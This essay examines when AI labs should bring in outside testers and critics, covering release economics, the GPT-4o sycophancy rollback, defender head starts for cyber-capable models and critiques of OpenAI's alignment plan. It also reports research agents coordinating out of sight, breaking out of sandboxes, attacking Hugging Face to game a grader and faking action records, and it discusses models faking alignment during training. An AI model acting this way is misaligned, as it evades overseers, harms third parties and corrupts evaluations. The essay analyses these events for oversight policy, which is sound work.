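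In an invented example, full adoption brings a benefit of 1 per period but does damage of 3 per period if the AI is harmful, and the second period counts for 90% as much as the first. Full adoption in the first period always reveals whether the AI is harmful, while half adoption has a 50% chance of revealing a harm that exists. If the chance that the AI is harmful is 40%, adopting it fully for one period loses 0.2 on average. But there is a 60% chance that it proves harmless and society gains another 0.9 by continuing to use it, which adds 0.54 on average. Full adoption therefore has an average net gain of 0.34, as long as society can withdraw the AI if it proves harmful.

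The table shows the best level of adoption in the first period under different assumptions. The last column shows the best level if laboratory work has a 50% chance of discovering a real harm before the second period.

| Chance that the AI is harmful | Nothing to learn | Only use teaches; can withdraw | Only use teaches; can't withdraw | Lab work teaches; can't withdraw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | All | All | 59% | None |
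| 36% | None | All | 44% | None |
| 40% | None | All | None | None |
| 50% | None | None | None | None |

(Some solutions printed in Gans's January 2024 draft contain algebraic slips, so these figures come from its payoff equations.)

At 36%, someone who would reject the AI if there were nothing to learn should adopt it in full if they can learn only by using it and can withdraw later. If they can't withdraw, they should still try it on a limited scale. At 30%, where everyone would otherwise adopt at once, being unable to withdraw is a reason to hold back some adoption. When lab work can reveal the harm and adoption is permanent, waiting for the lab results is best in every row, which is close to Acemoglu and Lensman's conclusion.

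They disagree mainly about whether anyone can discover the harm without deploying the technology, and the answer varies from one harm to another. Gans thinks learning in the lab works when the process under study stays the same outside it, as it more or less does with drugs and building materials, but is less reliable when people change their behaviour in response to the technology. For example, generative AI could demotivate students by making their work hard to assess, or give them a personal tutor, and a lab test would capture only the direct effects. Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, a summary of Gans's work, concludes that the case for a pause depends on what people can learn during it.

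An outside review lets a lab learn about a model before releasing it, and it works well for some purposes. Reviewers can find weaknesses in a safeguard just as customers can, and a mistake in a safety argument is easier to find by reading the argument than by releasing the model.

Gans's model also favors early release by assuming that full adoption reveals any harm by the next period, though real harms can take years to appear. Education may be the hardest case for both papers. Gans cites it as an area where a technology's effects can be learned only through use, while Acemoglu and Lensman suggest that schools may be unable to give up language models even after it becomes clear that students are learning less. If both are right, the best course is probably to try the technology in some schools and not others.

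### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how, in April 2025, the company had to choose between its testers' doubts and the results of a small trial with users. It was updating GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, and its changes included a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI thinks the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

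Before OpenAI launched the new version of GPT-4o, the automated tests looked good. The company had also given it to a small number of users in an A/B test, comparing their reactions with those of other users, and the people who tried it seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but none explicitly identified sycophancy, and some were more worried about tone and style. Staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while, but the release process had no test for it. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' reactions than to the testers' concerns and launched the new version.

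OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and finished it the next day. By Sunday, something was clearly wrong. Late that night, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI later called the launch "the wrong call".

Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* concludes that OpenAI released the update prematurely. The programmer Willison (2025) thought the biggest mistake was letting automated tests and A/B tests overrule the testers. That is easier to see in hindsight. Interconnects, a newsletter about AI, points out that odd models are common and that it can be very hard to tell what is off about one. It estimates that OpenAI checks hundreds of signals before a release, and nearly all of them except the testers' concerns were favourable. OpenAI hasn't published how often its testers feel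 that something is off about a model that turns out to be fine. Without that figure, nobody can say whether it would be sensible to delay every launch that raises such concerns.

The testers were also OpenAI's own employees, so the case is only indirect evidence about outside critics. An outsider with no stake in the launch might have objected more strongly, or might have missed the problem because they knew the earlier versions less well.

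Three days of public use revealed what all the tests had missed, which supporters of gradual release can cite as evidence. But the A/B test was itself a small gradual release, and its result was misleading because OpenAI was measuring whether people liked the responses, and people often like being flattered. A larger trial that measured the same thing would probably have produced the same misleading result with greater statistical confidence.

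The case is therefore stronger evidence against using approval to detect a harm that people enjoy than against consulting critics or releasing gradually. The testers suspected a problem they couldn't name, and the trial took the wrong measurements, though it included the right users. A critic who asked OpenAI which known risks it had no test for could have quickly linked the testers' suspicion to the missing measurement, because OpenAI's staff had already been discussing that risk.

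OpenAI said it would treat problems such as deception, unreliability and personality as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests look good, and would add tests for sycophancy to its release process. It also planned to let some users volunteer for an early "alpha" phase before certain launches, and to announce even small updates. It still said that real-world use helps it notice subtle problems that its tests miss.

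Restoring the old version was quick, but it couldn't undo what people had already done on the model's advice. OpenAI gave no estimate of how many people that affected.

### Releasing in stages

A staged release gives access to a small group first and widens it as evidence comes in, so the lab can learn from real use while fewer people are exposed. In 2026 Anthropic gave selected partners early access to Claude Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing so they could look for software vulnerabilities. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz et al., 2026) reports that Mozilla used the model to find and fix 271 vulnerabilities in its Firefox browser, roughly ten times as many as with Claude Opus 4.6. The same abilities would have been useful to an attacker. The UK AI Security Institute had found that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete a simulated multi-step network intrusion from start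 to finish.

OpenAI limited GPT-6 Astra differently that September, by restricting access to its most advanced cybersecurity features. This resembles what Acemoglu and Lensman call a regulatory sandbox, a policy that bars a new technology from the most dangerous sectors until a later date and lets the other sectors adopt it freely. They prove that if firms would bear only part of the damage they cause, some policy of this kind always does better than leaving them unregulated.

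What a lab learns from the first stage depends on who is in it. Mozilla's engineers could show Anthropic a great deal about what Mythos Preview can do to a browser. They couldn't show how a lonely person might come to depend on the model, and they couldn't show much about how a criminal would use it, because a lab picks trusted partners for being unlikely to misuse it. A red-teamer paid to imitate a criminal may teach the lab more about misuse than many trusted partners would.

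The size of the group also matters, since a small trial can miss a rare harm just as a short test can. If a model seriously harms one user in 10,000, a trial big enough to have a 95% chance of producing a case would harm about three people on average. Somebody has to be harmed before a lab can learn this from use, and a successful review before release avoids that.

### Giving defenders a head start

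Early access can also be valuable even if the lab learns nothing from it. *The Oracle's Gambit* models release as a game between a lab, a defender and an attacker. The lab first decides when the other two will each get its new model. The defender then tries to find a software flaw and write, test and ship a patch, while the attacker tries to find the same flaw and write code that exploits it. The attacker can also work backwards from the patch once it ships. Each round lasts a week, and a better model makes both players more likely to complete each step.

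Landolt and colleagues estimated those chances for five models. For Claude Opus 4.6, for instance, they put an attacker's weekly chance of completing an exploit at 14%, and for Mythos Preview at 26%. If the chance of completing a step is 26% a week, it takes about 3.8 weeks on average. Adding up the steps for a single flaw, and leaving out the option of working backwards from a patch, gives these average times:

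| Who has Mythos Preview (others have Opus 4.6) | Attacker has a working exploit | Defender ships a patch |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 11.7 weeks | 13.2 weeks |
| Everyone | 7.1 weeks | 10.2 weeks |
| Defender only | 11.7 weeks | 10.2 weeks |

Giving everyone the better model speeds up both attacker and defender, but the attacker's lead grows from about a week and a half to three weeks. The patch comes first only when the defender alone has that model. Even then, users take about nine more weeks to install the patch everywhere.

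In the full game with two flaws, the best policy for a release like Mythos Preview was to give defenders 24 weeks of exclusive access. This reduced the frequency of attacks from 0.34 under immediate public release to 0.27. With one flaw, the best window was typically 12 weeks. To allow for uncertainty in their estimates, Landolt and colleagues ran the one-flaw game 150 times for each of four successive model upgrades, with slightly different abilities each time. Early access for defenders was the best policy in 80% to 95% of runs, depending on the upgrade, and most often for Mythos Preview.

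The 168 days shouldn't be taken as a recommendation. The estimates of ability came from a single AI model that read benchmark results while playing the roles of five experts. No public data show what a week's delay costs a lab, so Landolt and colleagues had to choose a value, and the best window gets shorter as that cost rises. They are more confident that early access helps than about how long it should last.

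They also leave out competition between labs, which may be the biggest problem. In the game, attackers can use only the older model for the whole window. If a lead over rivals lasts about seven weeks, as Epoch AI found, attackers could get a comparable model from another company long before the 24 weeks end.

In *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, Commey (2026) builds a model of open-weight release around this possibility. The lab can keep control of access, give defenders a head start before publishing the weights, or publish them at once, either with safeguards or with few restrictions. If it keeps control, capable attackers and ordinary defenders both look for substitutes, such as a rival's model or, for the attackers, stolen weights. In Commey's baseline, attackers take just over a year on average to find one, and defenders take about 17 months. After one year of restriction, about 61% of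 the capable attackers would have a substitute, compared with 50% of the defenders.

In that situation, a lab that withholds a model to protect defenders may delay them more than the people it is worried about. But Commey doesn't conclude that the lab should publish. Opportunistic attackers, who lack the means to find a substitute, gain the most from publication, and nobody can recall published weights. Each of the four policies is best under some assumptions, and how often each is best depends strongly on the range of input values. Commey's analysis is therefore more useful for identifying what to find out than for choosing a policy, starting with how soon each group could get something equivalent elsewhere.

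Commey's condition for a useful head start is also stricter than simply giving defenders the model first. They must have their protection working before attackers find a substitute and before the public release. If defenders finish at an average rate of m per year, attackers find substitutes at a rate of s per year, and the window lasts T years, the paper's assumptions about timing imply that the chance of success is

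m/(m + s) · (1 − e^(−(m + s)T))

If defenders need three months on average, a 168-day head start works about 73% of the time with Commey's figure for attackers. It works only about 35% of the time if attackers get a substitute after seven weeks on average. A longer head start would barely help in that case, because attackers would usually have a substitute before the 168 days were up.

### Which harms suit which approach

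A lab should rely more on asking first when it can't reverse the release, as OpenAI did when it had outsiders review its tests before it published gpt-oss. The same applies when the lab could withdraw the model but a single early user might do irreversible damage with it, because the lab would learn of the danger only after the damage was done.

Gradual release also works only if somebody would notice the harm. Users had reason to complain about ChatGPT's flattery once they recognised it. But someone who uses a model to plan a crime will try to hide it, and an AI agent that evades its monitors leaves fewer traces as it gets better at doing so. In the economic models above, a period without visible harm counts as evidence of safety because a real harm is assumed to have had some chance of showing itself. When a harm is well hidden, a year without visible problems is very little evidence of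 safety, and the lab would do better to have skilled outsiders look for the harm, with enough access to find it.

Slow harms are hard to detect with either approach, because neither a review nor a trial of a few weeks can show what a model does to employment or children's education. People's habits also change after release. OpenAI admitted after the GPT-4o episode that far more people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice than a year earlier, and that this had not been a main focus of its safety work. By the time a slow harm becomes clear, people may depend on the technology too heavily to give it up. Delaying the launch by three weeks would do little about this. A lab would learn more by widening access slowly enough that some schools or workplaces still lack the model when the effects start to appear, so that researchers can compare them with those that have it.

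## What can critics of the whole plan add that testers cannot?

A lab can learn about the model it has built by having it reviewed before release or by releasing it gradually. Neither shows whether the executives' reasons for building and releasing models are sound. For example, OpenAI's policy of iterative deployment depends on the assumption that lessons from current models will carry over to later ones, which no test of a current model can confirm. Testers check whether a particular model does something bad, while critics of the whole plan examine the lab's reasons for going ahead and ask what it would do if those reasons were wrong.

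Critics of a lab's plan can work without access to the model, but they need to know what the plan is, and in 2022 that was hard to find out.

### A published plan and its critics

In August 2022 OpenAI described how it hoped to solve alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what their developers intend. It planned to train models on people's judgements of their answers, then train models to help people judge work too hard for them to judge alone, and eventually have models do alignment research.

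That December, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an alignment nonprofit, praised OpenAI for publishing the plan but rejected the plan itself. Their colleague Rob Bensinger, in *A challenge for AGI organizations, and a challenge for readers*, summarized the plan as a variant of "use relatively unaligned AI to align AI".

Yudkowsky and Soares valued the publication because writing a plan forces a company to put its crucial assumptions in one place. Staff can then notice when two assumptions conflict or new evidence undermines one, and change whatever depends on it. Outsiders can debate the plan, and labs can compete to have the most sensible one. Yudkowsky and Soares challenged Anthropic and DeepMind to publish their plans, with the sensitive parts obscured. Yudkowsky had the impression that neither company had a plan. Soares guessed that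 individuals at each company had different plans, none of which the organisation had agreed on. Bensinger admitted that they hadn't checked this with the labs and hoped they were wrong. Both companies had published statements of their approach by March 2023, though there is no evidence that they did so because of the challenge.

The post also asked readers to write their own critiques before Yudkowsky and Soares published theirs, to test whether the field would spot serious flaws without MIRI. One reader, who spent about two hours, mostly objected that OpenAI relied on assumptions it could not check. For example, OpenAI planned to use each model to help align the next. That works only if the company can hold back the next model until the alignment work is ready, or if the current one is sure not to do serious harm in the meantime. OpenAI hadn't said which condition it was relying on. The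 reader wanted it to state its assumptions, publish predictions that could prove them wrong, and set up a procedure for changing course if they failed.

The same reader noticed that OpenAI called research on interpretability (working out what happens inside a model) important to the plan, although no step of the plan seemed to use it. The reader compared this to a proof that never uses an assumption the theorem needs, which would make a mathematician suspect the proof.

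Another reader's argument applies to outside testers as much as to OpenAI. Developers choose between models by looking at how they behave. A sufficiently intelligent model that knows it is in training will behave well whether or not it is aligned, because an unaligned one expects developers to correct or discard a model that misbehaves. Good behaviour is then no evidence of alignment. If one in ten such models were aligned, one in ten of those that passed every test would be aligned too. The argument assumes that unaligned models can fake good behaviour perfectly, and so far they can't, as Apollo's tests of an early Claude Opus 4 showed. But if the argument is right about later models, a lab that plans to rely on tests of behaviour will eventually need another method, and it won't be able to tell from the tests when it does.

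*OpenAI's Alignment Plan is not S.M.A.R.T* judged the plan by a management checklist that requires goals to be specific, measurable, achievable, relevant and time-bound. Its author complained that OpenAI hadn't said when it would move from one phase to the next or how it would divide its resources between safety and making models more capable. The author also doubted that OpenAI's chief executive would stop work on more capable models if the alignment team found evidence that the plan was failing. *Thoughts on the OpenAI alignment plan* objected that an AI system able to speed up alignment research would also speed up AI research in general. Its author reasoned that the plan would therefore work only if safety required few resources, or if OpenAI had a large lead and the discipline to use it.

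### What Leike answered

Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's alignment work, thanked the readers and said he wanted more critiques. He had also written a longer defence, which he expected to give them more to criticise but not to persuade most of them. According to the copy in Longterm Wiki's *Jan Leike Argues for Alignment Optimism*, he was optimistic partly because AI was developing through language models, which he found easier to align than the game-playing agents that had once looked like the future. He also aimed only to align a system that could make more progress on alignment than people could, which was a more modest goal than solving the problem outright. He thought people could check such a system's research because evaluating work is generally easier than producing it.

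The most useful exchange came in the discussion under *Why I'm optimistic about OpenAI's alignment approach*, a forum post that linked to Leike's defence. A critic asked what would happen if alignment research turned out to involve philosophical problems. A commenter who appears to be Leike conceded that he was less optimistic about those, because philosophical arguments are often much harder to evaluate and an AI system might write a manifesto that was persuasive, wrong and very difficult to refute. He doubted that many such problems needed solving to prevent the worst risks. The critic answered that even a few could be a big problem.

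The critics didn't agree, but they had found a part of the plan where its main assumption, that evaluating work is easier than producing it, was weakest. A lab could then track how well its models did on work that is hard to evaluate.

OpenAI's plan later changed in ways that fit the critics' complaints, though nobody can say whether the critics caused the changes. In July 2023, Leike said in *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), an AXRP podcast interview, that OpenAI aimed to solve the alignment of superintelligence by mid-2027 and had committed 20% of the computing power it had secured so far. The plan now had a deadline and a budget, which the version that readers criticised had lacked. Leike left OpenAI the following year and now works at Anthropic.

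In January 2026, Leike reviewed how his bet was going in *Alignment is not solved*. Early in 2025 he was so nervous about deceptive models that he wrote an internal memo, which he says "didn't age well". In tests where an AI agent tries to draw a model into misbehaving and a second model judges the result, the scores of Anthropic's models improved greatly between May and November 2025. This counts against critics who expected more training by reward to make models steadily harder to align. But Leike says developers are still working "on easy mode", because people can read and understand what the models produce. Anthropic also spent a good part of 2025 on what he calls hard fuzzy tasks, where there is no clear way to mark an answer, and made little progress. That is very close to the weakness he seems to have conceded in 2022.

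He doesn't think it is fatal, because researchers can measure progress in much of alignment research, and models could try many ideas and repeat the promising experiments. A reader replied that human scientists catch one another's errors because they make different ones, whereas many copies of one model would tend to make the same ones. A tester examining one copy would be unlikely to raise this objection, because it concerns a whole field relying on that model.

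### Soares and Altman's draft

Sam Altman sent Soares a draft of OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* before the company published it in early 2023. This is less common than publishing a plan and hearing criticism after the company has committed itself. Soares later published his comments beside the draft and the final text, so readers can see what changed.

| Subject | Altman's draft | Soares's comment | Published text |
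|---|---|---|---|
| Getting it right first time | Releasing weaker systems would "avoid" having only one shot | It doesn't help with the one-shot problems he expects | It would "minimize" them |
| Gradual change | A gradual transition is better than a sudden one | Continuous release won't smooth out the sharp changes he expects | Unchanged |
| Learning from release | Release lets OpenAI learn as much as it can | Interpretability and similar research also teach a lot | Claim removed |
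| Safety and capability | The two often have to advance together | Capability runs far ahead; a pause would leave years of safety work to catch up on | Adds that the ratio of safety to capability progress must increase |
| When to change course | OpenAI would change its plans if the balance of benefits and harms shifted | Too vague; please spell it out | Specifies plans "around continuous deployment" |
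| Wide access to AGI | Share access widely and fairly | Reckless in the short term, like giving every household a nuclear bomb | Unchanged |
| Using AI to align AI | A sentence referring to the 2022 plan | This basically fails unless the early systems are already very aligned | Sentence deleted |

Of these changes, only the new sentence about the ratio commits OpenAI to much, and it gives no figure or date. Soares may not have prompted it, since Altman had other reviewers. The deletion in the last row is an even smaller concession than it looks, because elsewhere in the post OpenAI still planned to use AI to help find better alignment techniques. OpenAI also kept its policy of continuous release.

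Soares concluded that Altman had reworded sentences to leave room for more views, sometimes including Soares's, without changing his mind on the important disagreements. Soares partly blamed himself, because he had mixed his objections with so much agreement that they may have looked minor. He added blunter versions when he published. For instance, he had originally written only "+1" beside a sentence about growing caution, and he now added that OpenAI was probably on track to get everyone killed.

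The format probably made this worse. An executive who asks for comments on a document will naturally respond to each one by editing the document, and changing "avoid" to "minimize" is easy. Soares commented on more than twenty passages, and the few comments that mattered most to him were mixed in with quibbles about utopia. If Altman had asked Soares which one assumption he most wanted OpenAI to test, the answer would have been shorter and harder to address by rewording.

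Astral Codex Ten's *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*, a blogger's reply to the final text, imagined ExxonMobil announcing that it had listened to the world's top environmentalists and would do everything they wanted once climate change became a real threat. An environmentalist might feel heard and still notice that the company was pumping as much oil as before. A lab can gain a reputation for openness by consulting critics even if it changes nothing, so outsiders have some reason to be suspicious when it announces a consultation.

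### Reasons not to ask

People who reject the whole enterprise may have useful reasons, even if they always say no and an executive learns nothing from their verdict. Soares, for example, expected sharp changes in AI that had nothing to do with how gradually OpenAI released its models. If he is right, much of what OpenAI learns from each release won't apply to the models that matter most. An executive who thinks he is wrong can still ask what early evidence of such a change would look like, and have staff look for it.

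Critics of the plan can also question things that no model test covers, such as whether a rival is close behind. An executive might ask them which assumption would make them drop their objection if it proved true. Critics who can't name one are probably worth consulting once rather than before every release.

Many critics are also less predictable than the objection implies. Soares agreed with much of Altman's draft. In 2025, *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy* welcomed OpenAI's openness about its strategy and responded to that strategy in detail.

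A fairer objection is that outsiders lack inside knowledge. The S.M.A.R.T. critique said that ChatGPT's launch seemed not to have gone as OpenAI expected. Commenters replied that there was little evidence for this, and one warned that factual mistakes make it very easy for people at OpenAI to dismiss the rest of an argument. A lab can fix such mistakes with little effort by correcting the critic's draft. Some important flaws are also visible to anyone who reads carefully. A reader of OpenAI's 2025 strategy noticed that it seemed to let the company keep using models internally even when it knew they were misaligned, which the reader hadn't seen anyone else point out.

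Employees have inside knowledge and sometimes make the same criticisms as outsiders. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* began as an internal Anthropic document, and its author thanks Leike for comments on it. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* reports that Leike and his colleague Evan Hubinger agree nobody has yet faced the hardest part, overseeing systems smarter than people. So a lab may already employ good critics of its plan, but they can't easily argue that the company should stop the work it pays them to help with.

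A lab may also fear that a critic will leak the plan or campaign against it. Soares did go public, but he redacted parts of the draft at Altman's request. A critic can usually campaign without being consulted, but one who was consulted can also say that the lab heard the objection and ignored it. That would embarrass the lab, though the rest of society might be glad to know.

### Saunders's case for asking more widely

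William Saunders, who worked on alignment at OpenAI for three years before resigning, argues in *Principles for the AGI Race* that people making a decision that risks disaster should seek the broadest and most legitimate authority they can get. He discusses the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs while most of Congress knew nothing about it. He says that secrecy is sometimes justified, but that fear of leaks shouldn't always be decisive, and anyone who cites it should be able to describe a specific threat. A lab can also ask outsiders about hypothetical situations in advance, without revealing which situation is about to happen.

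At a minimum, Saunders wants people without a conflict of interest involved. For him, that rules out people with money or power at stake and also people who have worked hard to build something and make it safe, because he thinks they can't be trusted to think critically about how it might go wrong. Consulting outsiders is therefore partly about getting information and partly about who is entitled to decide. In his view, even an executive who already knew every objection would lack the authority to take the risk alone.

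He would also require overwhelming evidence that the benefits exceed the risks imposed on others. Benefits 1.1 times as large as the risks wouldn't be enough, but benefits ten times as large might be, unless the estimates were off by a factor of ten. He ranks an argument for safety in which independent critics have found serious flaws above one that no outsider has examined. He ranks both below evidence that the system has passed extensive attempts to make it do something dangerous.

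Saunders also describes a time when criticism changed a plan. The first draft of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework ranked risks up to "Critical", which included dangers to all of humanity, but left open whether the company would release a model at that level. A senior executive asked, in effect, whether OpenAI might sometimes want to release one. Saunders and several others argued for a commitment not to release models rated High or Critical unless the company could reduce the risk, and OpenAI adopted it.

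These critics were employees, and they succeeded while the rules were still in draft. They got a rule about what the company would do, which is more than Soares got from commenting on a statement of principles. The rule still let the chief executive overrule the safety advisers, and it gave outsiders no clear role. Many of those who spoke up have since left. OpenAI has now given a restricted release to GPT-6 Astra, which it rated Critical for cyber capabilities, so the executive's question is no longer hypothetical.

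### Promising to consult and promising to comply

Critics on AI safety forums have argued that a lab's promise only to consult outsiders achieves almost nothing. The promise changes nothing if the lab would have sought the advice anyway, and if it wouldn't have, there is little reason to expect it to listen. Telling an incautious person to be careful rarely changes how they think. These critics conclude that a promise matters only if it could make the lab do something it otherwise wouldn't, such as holding back a model until a particular sceptic agrees that the lab has shown it to be safe.

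This view seems right about promises as evidence of good intentions, but too strong about consultation itself. People sometimes change their minds after hearing an argument they would never have looked for. A promise to publish a reply to each objection also puts some pressure on the lab, since a weak reply would be embarrassing.

Giving a critic a veto also has problems. If the critic is certain to say no, the lab has in effect decided to stop, and if the critic is agreeable, the lab gains nothing. Soares was wary when Altman's draft called for public consultation on major decisions. He replied that he could support some of the sentiment but distrusted "design-by-committee" and wanted to see a detailed proposal.

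A lab could instead let critics help write conditions that bind it later. The reader who wanted OpenAI to publish predictions was asking for something like this. Saunders similarly wants any company that cites competition to justify haste to write down when it would stop racing, for example once its lead was large enough. Executives would agree to these conditions while they had less to lose, and the critics would have no say over any particular release.

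### Do people use advice and dissent?

An executive who sincerely wants advice may still give it too little weight. Psychologists usually study this by asking people a factual question, showing them somebody else's answer and letting them revise their own. *Advice Taking in Decision Making* (Yaniv and Kleinberger, 2000) used questions about matters such as the dates of historical events, and found that people gave their own opinion more weight than the adviser's. People in these experiments typically move about a third of the way towards the advice or a little less, although moving halfway would be more accurate on average if they and the adviser were equally well informed.

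That difference could decide whether a review happens. Suppose an executive puts the chance of a serious flaw in a model at 1% and an equally well-informed critic puts it at 8%. If the executive moves halfway to the critic's estimate, the result is 4.5%, which justifies the three-week review in the earlier example, where the break-even chance was about 4%. If the executive moves only 30% of the way, the estimate rises to 3.1% and the review doesn't happen.

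Yaniv and Kleinberger's explanation was that people know their own reasons but not the adviser's. They also found that advisers lose a good reputation more easily than they gain one. The commenter's warning about factual errors is therefore probably good advice for any critic who wants to be listened to again.

A lab might prefer to assign an employee to argue against the plan, which avoids leaks and hostile publicity. In a meta-analysis of experiments on such methods, Schwenk (1990) found that people made better decisions when a devil's advocate attacked a recommendation than when they simply received an expert's advice. The results were less clear when somebody also argued for a complete rival plan.

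An assigned critic seems a poor substitute for a real one. In *Devil's Advocate versus Authentic Dissent*, Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001) compared people who really disagreed with a group and people playing devil's advocate. The real dissenters prompted the others to think of more and better solutions, even when compared with devil's advocates who the group knew believed what they were arguing. Related work by Nemeth and colleagues that year suggested that a devil's advocate can lead people to think of more arguments for the view they already hold.

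It is uncertain how much of this applies to executives. These were mostly short laboratory exercises with little at stake, and the questions in the advice studies had known answers, whereas nobody knows yet whether OpenAI's plan will work. Executives also know more about their company than an outsider does, so they may be right to give the outsider's view less than half the weight. But they have careers and fortunes invested in the plan, which probably makes them listen less than the participants did. If Yaniv and Kleinberger's explanation is correct, it would help if critics explained their reasoning in full, rather than giving only a verdict or a probability, and if executives read it before settling on an answer.

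## At what stage should outsiders come in?

Someone critiquing a lab's plan can start before the lab has trained anything, but testers need a model, and labs usually give them one shortly before release. By then the lab has finished most of the training, chosen a launch date and perhaps promised the model to customers, so it loses revenue and lead time with every extra week. The testers can still get the lab to repair a safeguard or restrict access, but they have little chance of changing the model itself. Anthropic could act more easily on Apollo's objection to an early snapshot of Claude Opus 4 because it was still training the model.

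The company may also have been using the model internally for some time. Anthropic's staff began using the first version of Claude Mythos on 24 February 2026, and four months later the company had not released it to the public.

### Danger before release

METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, from January 2025, argued that a powerful AI model can harm the public before anyone outside the company has used it. Thieves could steal its weights, employees could misuse it in secret, or the model could sabotage research or try to escape. Carmakers run crash tests before they sell a car because the main danger is to the people who buy it, but a test just before an AI model's release can't prevent harm that happens earlier.

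METR also pointed out that training is harder to reverse than deployment. A lab can stop customers or staff from using a model, but someone can still steal the weights for as long as they exist. METR therefore wanted labs to forecast a model's capabilities before training it, and to test for dangerous ones before widespread internal use at the latest. It still considered tests before release necessary because they can prevent harm by customers.

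Apollo Research expects companies to use their most advanced systems internally for long periods before release, and perhaps never to release some of them. A company can use such a system to automate its researchers' work without competitors knowing. If a lab consults outside critics only before a release, they would never examine a model that it uses only internally.

*Beware delaying public deployment*, a 2026 essay on the AI Futures Notes blog, argues that delaying a release can make things worse if internal use continues. Suppose a lab uses a misaligned model to do AI research, and the model helps build a more capable successor with the same unintended aims. By the time the lab considers releasing a system that could take over, it may be too late to stop that system. It might fake good behaviour to pass the safety tests, or escape, and the lab would be under strong pressure to release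 something so useful. The essay concludes that the lab has a better chance of preventing a takeover at the earlier internal deployment.

Delaying a release widens the gap between the models inside the company and those everyone else can use. Outside researchers have only weaker models to study, governments and the public know less about what is coming, and a few people have sole use of the strongest systems. If a review holds up only the release, the lab's staff can keep using the model to speed up their research. According to the essay, this makes the delay dangerous, but it is also why the delay seems to the lab to have little downside.

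The essay's author accepts that delaying release reduces misuse in the short term. Releasing a model also lets other companies use it in their own AI research or train on its answers, which the author calls plausibly the biggest objection to release. The author guesses that the benefits of release are still larger, but could "easily change" their mind.

It is harder to accept the author's view that Anthropic should have released Mythos soon after training. That view rests on a judgement that the model posed little risk of a global catastrophe, but much smaller harms can justify a delay. In Landolt and colleagues' simulations, ordinary cyberattacks fell when defenders got Mythos Preview first.

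The essay's main recommendation is to delay a release only if the lab also slows development and internal deployment. A lab could apply this to outside review by not using the model in its own research until the reviewers finish. This would slow the lab's research somewhat, but the review would also cover the use that worries the author most.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In May 2026 OpenAI was training several research models that it didn't intend to release. It ran the agents in separate sandboxes, many without internet access, but they all got software packages from an internal service called Artifactory. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), an agent that was missing a file left a note in Artifactory on 12 May asking other agents for it. Other agents found such notes the next day and began leaving their own. By 26 May, agents had exploited a flaw in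 Artifactory to reach the internet.

An internal team noticed some of this around that time. Staff traced a 27 June monitoring alert to agents using Artifactory as a message board, but the on-call responders advised that the run didn't need to stop. After the agents' heavy use crashed Artifactory on 4 July, OpenAI blocked the routes it knew about and rebuilt the service, which erased the board. It resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July. The next day, agents found another way onto the internet and set up a new board.

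The agents were working on ExploitGym, a test in which a model must break into software through a particular weakness. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Between 11 and 13 July, the agents broke into Hugging Face's production systems. OpenAI detected suspicious activity on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face publicly disclosed the intrusion.

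Apollo Research argues that a test of a final model could not have caught this, because the problem arose much earlier in development. The facts support Apollo on the timing. About 95% of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, so no pre-release review would have covered it. Nearly all the others ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which METR had tested in June. METR had seen that model cheat, but it couldn't have discovered through an API that agents inside OpenAI had found a place to leave one another notes.

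Even a review before internal deployment would have been too late, because OpenAI was still training and testing the main model. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) quotes Marius Hobbhahn, Apollo's chief executive, as saying that a smart misaligned model "will cause harm during training or internal evals already".

Apollo intends to offer reviews during training, so it has an interest in this conclusion. Earlier access also wouldn't have been enough. OpenAI's own staff saw the message board about six weeks before the attack and again two weeks before, but the leaders responsible for incident response didn't realise how significant it was. OpenAI now says that some early signals could have triggered a faster response. Because the company already had the information, an outsider who could speak directly to those leaders might have helped.

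A reviewer could also have found some of the weaknesses without testing a model. Agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart shared a login to a service they could all write to, and a reviewer could have asked about that. They could also have asked what an agent would do if its task were impossible. Both questions are much easier to think of in hindsight, but a security reviewer might well have asked the first.

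### Six days on site

OpenAI then invited two METR employees and one from Redwood Research to investigate. They first came for two days and worked with about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. They returned twice, for six days in all, and eventually had about 1,300 transcripts covering the vast majority of the relevant activity.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files on the board, and that about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. The agents had already worked out how to generate the answers to their tasks. They attacked mainly to learn how the scoring program worked, because they believed it would reject answers obtained in the wrong way, though OpenAI's version didn't check for this. Agents recognised that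 the attack was outside their task but joined because they thought it would help the others. About 7% of the transcripts contained faked records of the agents' actions, though the investigators found only small experiments of this kind.

The investigators could establish much less about the causes. They had agreed with OpenAI on seven questions about the period from 26 June to 13 July. These didn't cover the earlier message boards, the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems or the company's planned repairs. They also didn't cover how training had produced the behaviour or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. The investigators couldn't run experiments on the main model, which OpenAI says it had locked away from its own researchers too.

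The investigators also couldn't read over a thousand very long transcripts in six days, so they had GPT-5.6 Sol do much of the analysis. It made mistakes and often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. Some of the attacking agents had run on the same model, and the investigators couldn't rule out that it had deliberately misled them.

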